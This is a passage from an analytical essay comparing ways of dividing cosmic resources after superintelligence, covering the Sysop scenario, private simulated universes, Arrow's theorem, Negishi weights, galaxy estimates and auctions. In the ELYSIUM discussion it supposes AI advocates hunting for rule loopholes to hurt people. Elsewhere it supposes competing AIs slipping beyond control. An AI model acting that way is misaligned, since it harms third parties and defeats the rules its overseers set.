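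Wilson replied that this sounded like domain protection with everyone starting in the same domain. In theory, he said, the builders wouldn't need to add the clause, because the extrapolation would produce it if it was a good idea. In practice, he suspected the result would depend heavily on how the designers set up the process, but he still preferred adjusting the process to writing the rules directly. Yudkowsky had rejected individual volition as a starting point the year before, so Wallace was asking for a guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to the AI.

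### Yampolskiy's simulated universes

Yampolskiy divides the problem of aligning an AI with humanity into three parts: learning each person's values, combining them in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes the first part is solved, and his personal universes, which he also calls Individual Simulated Universes, would remove the need to combine values. He republished the paper in 2022 as *Metaverse*, with the same assumption.

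The occupant might be an upload or keep a biological body, which robots would look after. The universe need not be pleasant or fair, and someone who wanted to be a king, a slave or a villain could be one. Yampolskiy expects simulations to become so detailed that nobody inside could tell them from base reality, his term for the physical world that runs them. He thinks occupants should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that their surroundings don't come to feel unreal. They could also have an undo button for actions they regretted. Whether the other inhabitants would have feelings is a separate problem.

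People could visit one another's universes and pick up new values there. Two or more could share a universe if they agreed on a set of values, but it would suit each of them less well than a universe of their own, so Yampolskiy wants to give them a "divorce" option. Chandra's religious community would have to share a universe. Its members would still need to combine their values, for example to decide how strictly to keep the day of rest. This would be easier for them than for a planner for all humanity, because they chose one another and could leave.

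Another superintelligence would act as the operating system of base reality and allocate resources to the universes. Yampolskiy quotes a similar picture from the writer Daniel Faggella, in which a single power rules the physical world and keeps everyone's hardware safe while people live in virtual worlds. The arrangement has much in common with the Sysop Scenario and carries the same risk, that a failure of the AI allocating the resources could harm everybody. Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that a failure would harm only one simulated universe and its inhabitants, but this is true only of an AI that runs a single universe.

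He admits several weaknesses. People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or base reality itself, although he thinks base reality would be easier to secure once most people had left it. He leaves the security of the hardware to future work. He advises against making the universes compete, since their AIs might become adversaries that even the superintelligence in base reality could not control. Nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect people. Designers would need a measure of how well each universe serves its occupant, and he warns that such measures are hard to design and easy to abuse.

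Yampolskiy nonetheless concludes that his approach is "strictly superior" to a single compromise for every possible agent except those that value worse alignment for others. If Ana wants Ben to live in a world he hates, for example, separate universes may leave her worse off than a common plan that she controls.

Some people who wish nobody harm could also lose. In the earlier example, adding up utilities gave Ben a city on all 120 units. If his ideal city needs the computing power of 100 units, he will be worse off with a universe that runs on 40. So the claim also requires plentiful resources. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, which would be more than a hundred for each person now alive. That might be enough for Ben, but not for someone who wants as many happy minds as possible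 to exist.

### A private utopia as the least to expect

In 2021 Wei Dai argued that most people's moral beliefs come more from competition for status than from careful thought, so a future shaped by AIs that served those people faithfully might still be terrible. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that, given a reasonable way of combining people's values, the future should be at least as good as one in which the AI builds everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as its owner wants. Kosoy claimed only that this future was easy to imagine and far better than extinction, not that it was the best possible one.

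In Kosoy's proposal, groups who agreed on a utopia could share it, and the AI could fill each utopia with any number of new people. Owners could not simulate existing people without their consent. They could still create low-status people in order to lord it over them, and Kosoy conceded that this could be bad.

Yampolskiy proposed separate worlds as an alternative to combining people's values, whereas Kosoy used them as a minimum standard for judging the combination. An AI that could choose private utopias should choose something else only if it is better. Dai asked why combining values would meet this standard. Suppose a large group wants to simulate someone they hate in order to punish that person, and only the victim and a few others object. A procedure that counts everyone's preferences might allow this. Kosoy answered with a bargaining procedure designed to limit the influence of such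 preferences.

Dai also doubted that isolated utopias would suit people who spend much of their lives competing with one another, and thought such utopias might waste most of the universe. Dai roughly guessed that they would fall about midway between extinction and the ideal on a logarithmic scale. If extinction is worth 1 and the ideal is worth 10⁴⁰, the midpoint is 10²⁰, which is almost nothing compared with the ideal. A utilitarian who counts total wellbeing would therefore be nearly as disappointed as if everyone had died. Yudkowsky's defence of the 90 per cent loss also depended on using a logarithmic scale.

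Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian, and that the aim was an outcome almost everyone would find much better than extinction, and good enough that nobody would start a war or an AI race to get a better one. Dai was not a committed utilitarian either, but did not want to rule out becoming one after long reflection. Kosoy's minimum should reassure people who mainly care about their own lives and those of people close to them, but it offers much less to anyone still unsure how the rest of the universe should be used.

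### Recent versions

Yudkowsky now calls for a global ban on superintelligence. In *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger recalls hearing him propose the Sysop in about 2001 and traces how his views changed. Other writers have kept developing the idea of separate worlds. Roko's *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024) would give each person their own utopia and an AI advocate for their interests. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and using a utopia as a weapon.

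In the comments, Thomas Cederborg objected that these advocates would be dangerous even if the rules were perfectly enforced. In his example, Bob wants an ethical AI to build his utopia and believes that such an AI must punish heretics like Steve. Bob's advocate will then search for a way to hurt Steve that the rules allow. It is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules, so if one loophole is closed, it can find another. The Sysop Scenario is less exposed to this problem because a single AI decides which of Bob's requests to refuse and carries out the rest. ELYSIUM, by contrast, would have billions of advocates, each looking for ways to satisfy one person.

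Roko suggested stopping Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Another suggestion was to let people block one another's activities by giving up an equal amount of their own resources. If Chandra spent 40 units on something, Ana and Ben could stop it by giving up 40 units between them, and all 80 units would be destroyed. Roko hoped that the waste would encourage people to negotiate. Cederborg replied that people with modest needs would hardly miss the resources they gave up. Ten of them could destroy everything that nine other people had by giving up nine-tenths of their own resources, and could use the threat to control how the nine lived.

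*V.5 — Dominions*, a more recent essay, relies on isolation. Its "Dominions" have fixed quotas of resources and cannot reach one another over a network, much as an operating system keeps one program from altering another's memory. Aggression between them would be physically impossible, so nobody would need to police it. The essay also argues that no other system would be better for some people than this one without being worse for others, but it considers only systems that leave decisions to the people affected and do not force outcomes on them. This excludes a common plan that overrode Ana's wishes for the sake of Ben and Chandra, so the argument cannot show that division is better than aggregation.

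## What does division avoid that combining values does not?

A planner who adds up utilities has to decide how one person's scale compares with another's. Division can avoid that comparison inside the shares, provided that people care only about what happens in their own. To state this condition exactly, write an outcome as a list

(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ),

in which *x*₁ describes everything that happens in the first holder's share, *x*₂ everything that happens in the second holder's share, and so on. Preferences are separable if every holder *i* has a utility function of the form

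*U*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

Ana's utility then depends only on her own land, not on what Ben or Chandra does with theirs. Economists call such preferences selfish, but Ana could still devote her whole share to the welfare of wolves, as long as she is indifferent to the wolves in Ben's share. Many real preferences fail this condition. People may object to how others live, suffer from others' pollution, or, like the million galaxy owners in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, value happy civilisations in other people's shares as well as their own.

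### Choosing alone inside a fixed share

Suppose that the boundaries are final and preferences are separable. Each holder can then pick the best use of their own share without knowing what anybody else wants. A planner who still wanted to add up utilities, with positive weights *w*, would try to maximise

*w*₁*u*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Ana's choice changes only her own term, so the planner should want her to make that term as large as possible, whatever the weights are. In the earlier example, where one plan covered all 120 units, tripling Chandra's figures changed the chosen plan from a city to a religious community. Tripling them changes nothing if each person has 40 units and preferences are separable. The planner and a defender of division therefore agree about how each share should be used, though they can still disagree about how large the shares should be.

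### Arrow's theorem and rankings of divisions

Separability does not escape Arrow's theorem, even though Arrow required a method of aggregation to handle every possible combination of rankings and separability rules out many of them. Some other restrictions on preferences do solve the problem. For example, if three people are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite rate and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction, majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

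Separability does not have this effect. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chandra vote on three ways to divide the 120 units, and each cares only about getting more land.

| Division | Ana | Ben | Chandra |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Q | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| R | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Ben and Chandra prefer Q to P, Ana and Chandra prefer R to Q, and Ana and Ben prefer P to R. The votes form a cycle, as they did over wilderness, city and religious community.

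*Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) surveys proofs that cover all methods of ranking, not only majority voting. *Arrow's Theorem for Economic Domains and Edgeworth Hyperboxes* (Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton, 1995) considers dividing fixed amounts of two or more goods among people who care only about what they receive themselves. If a ranking follows any unanimous preference and compares two divisions using only people's rankings of those two, then a single person's preferences decide the ranking among divisions that give everybody some of each good. The theorem also applies to assigning dormitory rooms, if there are at least four students and each cares only about their own room.

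Most of these proofs rely on outcomes that differ in every share. Ana, Ben and Chandra may each rank what happens in their own share in any order. Three such outcomes can therefore cause all the same problems as three plans for the whole territory.

Division avoids the problems of combining values because it doesn't need a common ranking. Le Breton and Weymark report better results for rules that only have to choose an outcome. Their example gives everyone an equal share of every good and then lets people trade at market prices. If everyone prefers having some of each good to having none of one of them, this rule wastes nothing, treats people alike and ignores preferences about impossible divisions. Arrow's consistency requirement says that if the options shrink and the chosen one remains, the rule must still choose it. The rule meets this requirement only trivially, because an efficient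 division uses up all the resources and so is never possible when there are fewer of them.

A disadvantage of division is that it does not rank outcomes. If a flood ruins ten of Ana's units, the division determines who owns the remaining land, but not whether the outcome would be better if Ben and Chandra gave her some of theirs.

### What trade adds

Two people with equal amounts of identical land may have nothing to exchange, but if their shares include different kinds of resources, trade can make both better off. In the earlier example from *Stratified Utopia*, one party strongly prefers nearby resources and the other distant ones. If each starts with half of each kind, they can swap until each has all of the kind it prefers, which raises both scores from 50.5 to 100.

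The swap is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off by their own preferences. Nobody has to know whether a point on one party's scale is worth more than a point on the other's, because each party compares only its own position before and after.

### Rescaling Ben's utility

The comparison becomes unavoidable when a planner who adds up utilities decides how much land each person gets. Suppose that Ana and Ben have 80 units of identical land between them. If Ana gets *a* units and Ben gets *b*, Ana's utility is ln(*a*) and Ben's is *b*/40. Extra land matters less to Ana the more she already has, while every unit is worth the same to Ben. Since *b* = 80 − *a*, the planner maximises

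ln(*a*) + (80 − *a*)/40.

The sum is largest when 1/*a* = 1/40, so Ana and Ben each get 40 units, as they would under equal division. Multiplying Ben's utility by ten makes it *b*/4 without changing his preferences. The sum is then largest when 1/*a* = 1/4, so Ana gets 4 units and Ben gets 76.

| Multiplier on Ben's utility | Ana's land if the planner maximises the sum | Ana's land under equal division | Weight on Ben's utility that would make the sum agree with equal division |
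|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |

The planner can't tell from Ben's choices which row it should use. Extrapolated volition has a similar problem. Yudkowsky wants a wish to count for more if people hold it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", so the AI would need some way to compare those between people. If the planner relies on what people report, Ben also has a reason to exaggerate. Under equal division, he can't get a larger share by exaggerating, although he may still bluff when he trades.

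Avoiding comparisons between people's utility scales can also be a fault. Suppose the scales are comparable and Ben's utility really is *b*/4. Moving 36 units from Ana to Ben would then lower Ana's utility by about 2.3 and raise Ben's by 9. Equal division misses this gain unless the two can trade.

### Is equal division a weighted sum in disguise?

The last column of the table suggests that equal division is itself an aggregation rule, which is a serious objection. When Ben's multiplier is 10, equal division maximises ln(*a*) + 0.1 × *b*/4, a weighted sum in which Ben's utility counts for a tenth as much as Ana's. People who choose equal division because they find a planner's weights arbitrary may be accepting equally arbitrary weights without noticing.

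The economist Takashi Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved a general result of this kind. Under standard assumptions such as non-increasing returns, the outcome of trade in a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from a little more to spend. At the maximum, moving a little income from one person to another must leave the weighted sum unchanged, so weight times marginal utility must be the same for everyone. With inverse weights, this product is 1 for each person.

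Land can take the place of income in the example. At 40 units, one more unit would give Ana about 1/40 and the rescaled Ben 1/4. The inverses are 40 and 4, so Ben's weight is 0.1 if Ana's is 1.

These implicit weights, now known as Negishi weights, can favour the rich. If everybody's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, the marginal utility of wealth is 1 divided by wealth, so each person's weight equals their wealth. If Ana and Ben had such utilities, and she owned 70 units and he owned 10, her utility would in effect count seven times as much as his in a market. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* criticises the use of such weights to judge government policy because they can favour the rich.

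The objection proves less about division than it first appears to, because nearly every outcome that wastes nothing maximises some weighted sum of utilities, even one that gives Ana 79 of the 80 units. A planner who adds up utilities needs weights before choosing an outcome, whereas a defender of division chooses the shares first and an economist can calculate the weights afterwards. If Ben's utility scale changes, the calculated weight changes but the boundary stays where it was.

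A planner can also avoid the effects of rescaling by maximising the geometric mean of utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. Multiplying Ben's utility by ten multiplies this mean by the same factor for every division, so the best division stays the same. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) explain that for a broad class of utility functions, including those in which doubling all of a person's goods doubles their utility, maximising a weighted version of this mean gives the same result as a competitive market. The swap of nearby for distant resources is an example, because its geometric mean of 100 is the highest any division can give.

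This rule needs an agreed zero point instead of an agreed unit. If Ana's utility is ln(*a*) and Ben's is *b*/40, it gives Ana about 20 of the 80 units, whatever the multiplier on Ben's utility. But if the planner adds 1 to Ana's utility, which also leaves her preferences unchanged, she gets only about 17.

A planner might also arrive at equal shares by aggregating something other than values. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an AI seeks to increase people's power, roughly their ability to reach whatever goals they might have. In one example, the AI divides a resource between two people, and the amount each receives determines how many yes-or-no choices they control. If each additional amount brings fewer extra choices than the last, the AI splits the resource equally. If the number of choices grows with the square of the amount, it gives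 everything to one person. A slightly different formula gives one of the two people about 14 per cent of the resource.

Equality therefore depends both on how resources turn into power and on how strongly the AI's objective penalises unequal power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) acknowledges that such a penalty may seem extreme and defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Someone who believes in such rights could give people shares directly, without relying on a calculation to produce them.

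Whoever sets the shares in a division favours some people over others, just as a planner does by setting weights on people's values. But people can check a division by measuring land or energy, without measuring anyone's utility, and a dispute about utility scales cannot change the shares. This is valuable when nobody trusts the planner to compare utilities correctly. It is less valuable if an AI could compare them reliably, because equal division would then ignore information about who would gain most from the resources.

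### Protection from majorities

Under a common plan decided by vote, Ana and Ben can outvote Chandra whenever they agree about her land. If she has her own share, she doesn't need their support. Yudkowsky considered it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and would rewrite the process to exclude the other 20 per cent. But he did not want programmers to add a rule against this, since they might also rule out something that made more sense than they realised.

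Another of his examples is a problem for division. The selfish 80 per cent might adopt a rule that anyone with computing power may use it however they like, including to create and torture innocent beings. This divides resources without any background rules. It does no harm to the people who vote for it, and the victims do not exist yet. Separate shares protect the people who hold them, but everyone else depends on the background rules, which a majority might write.

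A majority can also protect people who cannot look after their own interests. Yudkowsky thought that an AI following only an infant's volition might never help it become an ordinary adult, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at adulthood. The other 95 per cent of humanity might reasonably want a say in that. An infant with a share of resources would need a guardian, and someone other than the infant would have to define the guardian's duties.

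### Containing mistakes

Suppose that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding people's values so badly that everything under its control is lost. If one AI runs a common plan, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If a hundred AIs each run an equal share and their errors are independent, about ten shares will probably be lost, and the chance of losing them all is 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The expected loss is 10 per cent in both cases. Division would therefore greatly reassure someone who wants some part of humanity to survive, but it would make no difference to someone who cares only about the expected number of happy lives.

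The errors may not be independent. If the hundred AIs have the same design, the same misunderstanding may occur in every share. Yampolskiy sets this problem aside by assuming that value learning is solved. Failures may also spread if a failed AI can attack its neighbours, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a Sysop.

Separation can also let a mistake persist. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolated volition to look for future regrets and correct their causes in advance: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Ana's AI could do the same for her within her share. But if Ana would never regret a cruel practice, nobody else would have the authority to stop it unless it broke a background rule.

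### Room for experiment

Nozick's case for trying many kinds of community also applies to AI systems. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post about agreements between major powers, argues that having even two systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade, in which people with different values exchange concessions. A commenter replied that the competition might be unhealthy, with war, threats and a wasteful race for resources in space, and preferred one joint superintelligence over which the United States and China would each have some influence.

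People learn from an experiment only if they can observe it. Yampolskiy thinks people should probably forget that they live in a simulation, but then they could not compare their universe with others. People also judge results by their own values, so Ana might learn very little about running a wilderness from the success of Ben's city. A planner for everybody could also try different policies in different districts. Long trials would suit extrapolated volition, which is supposed to leave options open where it cannot predict what humanity will decide.

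The main difference is that division lets a holder of resources continue an experiment that everyone else considers a failure. Yudkowsky's comparison of America in 1800 with America in 2000 illustrates the benefit and the danger. Some states could abolish slavery long before the whole country was ready to, but others kept it until national law ended it.

### Less reason to fight over the AI

If whoever controls the first superintelligence decides everything, each faction has a reason to build it first or seize it. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people this motive. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake, and concluded he should follow the same advice. Neither side would agree to extrapolate only the other side's values, so both would have to include everybody's. He said he did not know whether two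 such projects would still find something to fight over.

A guaranteed share might do more to reduce the motive to fight, since a group that fears losing the argument after extrapolation would still keep its land. But other compromises also reduce that motive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example with deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. A winner-takes-all contest has an expected value of 50 for each side. If the welfarists choose the methods that interfere least with what the ecologists care about, both sides get 60 for certain under a shared policy, without dividing the land.

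How well a share deters fighting depends on how people value additional resources. In the example with 80 units, Ana's logarithmic utility falls without limit as her land approaches zero, so she would never risk losing it all. Ben's utility is proportional to his land. If he thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of winning all 80 units, he expects 48 from a fight, which is better than the 40 he would be sure of under the division. He would accept the division only if fighting would destroy enough land to bring his expected amount below 40. If it destroyed a quarter, he would expect 0.6 × 60 = 36.

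Many people might resemble Ben more than Ana. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* accepts that enlarging a mansion soon adds little value, but argues that the same may not be true of adding years of life. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could support nearly a thousand times as many years of experience. Someone who wants to live as long as possible may therefore keep wanting more resources, however large their first share is.

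A promised share also has to be credible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that if the great powers don't agree early and one of them pulls ahead, it will be too late to negotiate and the losers may get nothing. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* expects treaties on sharing resources to need monitoring and enforcement, probably with AI's help. A country that shares the doubts about property rights in *On Owning Galaxies* has little reason to stop racing in exchange for a promise of galaxies.

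## How large would each share be, and who would receive one?

There may be enough galaxies for everyone now alive to have more than one. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for everything that humanity could still influence with signals travelling at the speed of light. It extends about 16.5 billion light years in every direction, and the expansion of space puts anything farther away out of reach. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. That is about 2.5 for each of the 8 billion people alive.

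Spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies than light could, because they travel more slowly. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes probes that each carry a 30-gram machine able to build whatever it needs, including copies of itself, from local materials. Rockets would slow the probes on arrival. Nuclear fission could stop a probe travelling at half the speed of light, fusion one at 80 per cent, and antimatter one at 99 per cent. About six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to begin settling every galaxy within range.

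Other estimates count stars. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) estimate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that humanity could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals sent now would eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

| Estimate | Total | Equal share for each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, at the speed of light | 20 billion galaxies | 2.5 galaxies |
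| Armstrong and Sandberg, at 99% of it | 4.13 billion galaxies | half a galaxy |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, at 80% | 762 million galaxies | a tenth of a galaxy |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, at 50% | 116 million galaxies | a seventieth of a galaxy |
| *A Map of the Universe* | 2 × 10²¹ stars | 250 billion stars |
| Bostrom and colleagues | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars | 125 million to 12.5 billion stars |

The figures vary so much partly because nobody knows how fast probes could travel or how many small, faint galaxies there are. Even the lowest figure would give each person 125 million stars. If people never left the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars, they could still have about 31 each. There is little need to hurry, because only about three galaxies move out of reach every year. A civilisation that spent a million years deciding how to divide the galaxies would lose about 0.02 per cent of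 them.

### Energy and computing power near the Sun

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI might change the economy, has made similar estimates for energy. Humanity now uses on the order of 10¹³ watts. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and capturing 5 or 10 per cent of it would supply at least a million watts per person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could power the equivalent of 50,000 brains, or instead 10,000 robots that each used as much energy as a human body. Hiring 50,000 skilled people to work day and night at $100 an hour would cost about $44 billion a year.

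The rest of the Solar System offers roughly two billion times as much solar energy as the Earth receives. Shulman considers a future in which each person has the equivalent of 50 trillion brains, which would take about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. So a share could be enormous by present standards even if nobody visited another star.

### Who would be satisfied with an equal share?

Suppose that Ana's satisfaction with *r* stars is

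*r*/(*r* + 1),

where 1 would be perfect. One star gets her halfway and 99 stars get her to 99 per cent. With 125 million stars, she would have more than 99.999999 per cent of what she could ever want. Ben wants as many happy lives as possible, and the number he can support is proportional to his stars. An equal share gives him one eight-billionth of what he could achieve with everything. Discovering a thousand times as many galaxies would support a thousand times as many lives in Ben's share, but he would still control only one eight-billionth of the total.

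Bostrom and colleagues use the term resource-satiable for values like Ana's, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. They think most people's desire for power is also limited. For example, most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's.

A rich civilisation could satisfy such values with a very small share of its resources. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, which means satisfying values that few people oppose whenever this takes only a minute fraction of the total. In a very rich world, it may hardly matter whether the powerful give away 1 per cent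 or 10 per cent, as long as they give something.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply similar reasoning to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from each unit of resources than humans do. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. A utilitarian maximising total wellbeing would consider the compromise about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. An ordinary human might consider it more than 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything. By Ord's count, 0.01 per cent would be two million galaxies, or about 60 million stars for each person if those galaxies were like the Milky Way.

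With some desires, no division can satisfy everyone, however large the total. If Ana and Ben each want more than the other has, at most one of them can get what they want.

### Four rules for dividing the resources

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has compared four rules for dividing resources once a well-behaved superintelligence exists. He is mainly concerned with how people would act beforehand, because anyone who expects a particular rule has a reason to prepare for it.

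Resources could be divided according to what people already control. This might happen by default if the profits from AI kept going to its owners. Hubinger objects that the owners might do nothing good with galaxies. The prospect of such a division would also encourage people to acquire as much AI as they could and neglect its safety.

An equal division among everyone alive removes that incentive, but Hubinger thinks it would make present people oligarchs over future people and might make present values permanent. An equal division would also reward groups for converting others and having like-minded children before it takes place.

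The superintelligence could instead put resources wherever they would produce the most value, without favouring people who already exist. Hubinger finds this closest to ideal but doubts that present people would agree to it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, simple utilitarianism would favour the digital minds, and humans could end up with nothing. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that people who expected this would have a strong incentive to prevent it.

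Finally, people could receive resources in proportion to the good they had done. Hubinger thinks this gives the best incentives, although someone who did a lot of good might still use a galaxy badly. The same commenter doubted that the incentives would be good. Suppose that Ben can either build an AI himself, with a 10 per cent chance of saving the world and a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, or let a more careful team try, with a 15 per cent chance of success. If he is selfish enough, he will build it himself, because he would get a huge reward only if his own AI succeeded, and he couldn't be punished if the world ended. A low cap on rewards would reduce the temptation.

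Hubinger prefers some combination of the AI's judgement and rewards for past contributions, but he would rather ask the superintelligence than commit it to any of the four options.

Bostrom and colleagues do not choose among these rules, but their criteria for allocation limit how anyone could apply the rules. Their criterion of universal benefit requires some share for everybody alive during the transition to superintelligence, because everybody bears the risk. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She owns little and has contributed nothing to AI, so a division based strictly on ownership or contribution might leave her out. Their criterion of continuity counts against unnecessary upheaval and concentration of wealth. An equal division of unowned galaxies would be compatible with it, since nobody would lose anything they now have, but so would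 a very unequal division in which everyone received a decent minimum.

### Must present people pay for the future?

Another commenter defended equal division and thought the "tyranny of the present" made perfect sense, since people can be expected to pursue what they value. The commenter argued that a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy people should use their own share to do it. Demanding that others contribute theirs would break off cooperation and invite them to do the same. The commenter also thought that superintelligence would arrive too soon for a race to have children to matter much.

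Someone answered that people who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would not give everything to the early ones. The defender of equal division saw no need to think that way, because late people might differ systematically from early people. The defender added that nobody needed to promise anything in advance, because an AI acting for its owner would find any good argument for helping late people.

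This reply works well against Ben if he wants to take Ana's share to create more happy lives. It works less well against people born later, who can ask why the galaxies belonged to Ana and Ben in the first place, even if they aren't utilitarians. Telling Ben to use his own share assumes that the present generation is entitled to divide everything, which the objection disputes.

### Distance and quality

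Two shares of 2.5 galaxies could differ enormously in value, because distant galaxies will lose contact with Earth. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the radius of the affectable universe as a travel budget, and each journey or message uses up the distance that light could have covered in the same time. A ship travelling a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses *R*/*v*, and each later message uses *R*. A colony can therefore exchange *n* one-way messages with home if

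*R*/*v* + *nR* ≤ 16.5 billion light years.

At half the speed of light, ships could reach places 8.25 billion light years away, but settlers there could never send a message home. Only settlers within 5.5 billion light years, about 30 per cent of the reachable volume, could do so. Settlers in about one-eighth of the reachable volume could send a message and receive an answer. A colony in a galaxy 6 million light years away could exchange more than 2,700 messages with home.

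If Chandra wants her community to remain part of a wider religion, she might refuse to trade one nearby galaxy for a hundred distant ones. Ben might not mind being isolated if he could create just as many happy lives there.

Resources also differ in how usable they are. About 98 per cent of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. Stars will turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. Two holders with equal numbers of stars could therefore have very different amounts of usable energy, depending on their technology and on whether they have a suitable black hole.

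### An auction with equal budgets

Economists call a division envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. Each person judges all the shares by their own values.

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described an auction that passes this test. Castaways on an uninhabited island receive equal numbers of clamshells, which have no other use, and bid with them for everything on the island. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and everyone is content with what they have bought. Since all the castaways have the same budget, anyone who wanted another person's purchases could have bought them instead.

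Suppose that 30 of the 120 units of land now lie beside a harbour and 90 lie inland. Ana cares only about area, so she values every unit equally. Ben values a harbour unit as much as four inland units, and Chandra values it as much as two. Each has 100 clamshells. Demand for each kind of land equals supply if a harbour unit costs 4 shells and an inland unit costs 2.

| Person | Land bought | Value they put on Ana's land | Value they put on Ben's land | Value they put on Chandra's land |
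|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 inland | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Ben | 25 harbour | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Chandra | 5 harbour, 40 inland | 50 | 50 | 50 |

After the auction, nobody prefers another person's land, even though Ana has twice as much as Ben. If each had received 10 harbour units and 30 inland units, the land would have been worth 40 to Ana, 70 to Ben and 50 to Chandra. The auction gives Ana and Ben land they value more than this and leaves Chandra no worse off. Equal areas with different mixes of land can leave one person valuing another's share far more than their own. If Ben received all 30 harbour units and 10 inland units, while Ana and Chandra received 40 inland units each, Chandra would value Ben's land at 70 and her own at 40.

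An auction of galaxies could account for distance and quality in the same way, with people who want to stay in touch bidding up the price of nearby ones. The auction would not make everyone equally satisfied. Dworkin thought that people with expensive tastes should pay for them themselves, although he proposed a form of insurance for people with disabilities. Someone like Ben, who wants unlimited happy lives, would get no extra clamshells.

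The auction also doesn't settle who deserves a budget, and people who do not yet exist cannot bid. If Ana started with 1,000 clamshells because she was already rich, the same procedure would divide resources based on present wealth.

### What would new people receive?

As Drexler and Yudkowsky warned, giving every new person an equal share could soon exhaust the supply. Suppose everyone starts with 2.5 galaxies like the Milky Way, or about 600 billion stars. If digital minds count as people and their copying doubles the population every year, each person's share will fall below one star after 40 years.

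Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar difficulty with a basic income. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, equal payments will eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Payments intended to give everyone equal benefits would mostly go to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

Giving newcomers nothing would avoid this, but the first generation and its chosen heirs would then own everything. Several compromises are possible:

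- Parents could post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or governments could ration permits to create new minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose both.
- Creators could endow each new mind with a minimum, as Yudkowsky suggested. Bostrom and colleagues would also allow some "free" births while the economy is growing, provided that the population grows no faster.
- The first generation could reserve some galaxies and release them at a fixed rate to people born later. A burst of copying would then dilute only the shares of people born in the same period.

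Shulman and Bostrom recognise that governments would violate an important freedom if they restricted human reproduction today. But they ask whether people would accept restrictions if humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably impose limits, so similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory.

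These rules could prevent poverty but still leave newcomers very unequal. If the minimum were one star, Chandra could use her 600 billion stars to create almost 600 billion people with one each, while Ana's only child might inherit 600 billion. A person created by Chandra could reasonably object to their share depending on who made them, and the minimum would not resolve that objection. Creators might also treat new minds badly, which is a separate problem.

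### Inherited galaxies

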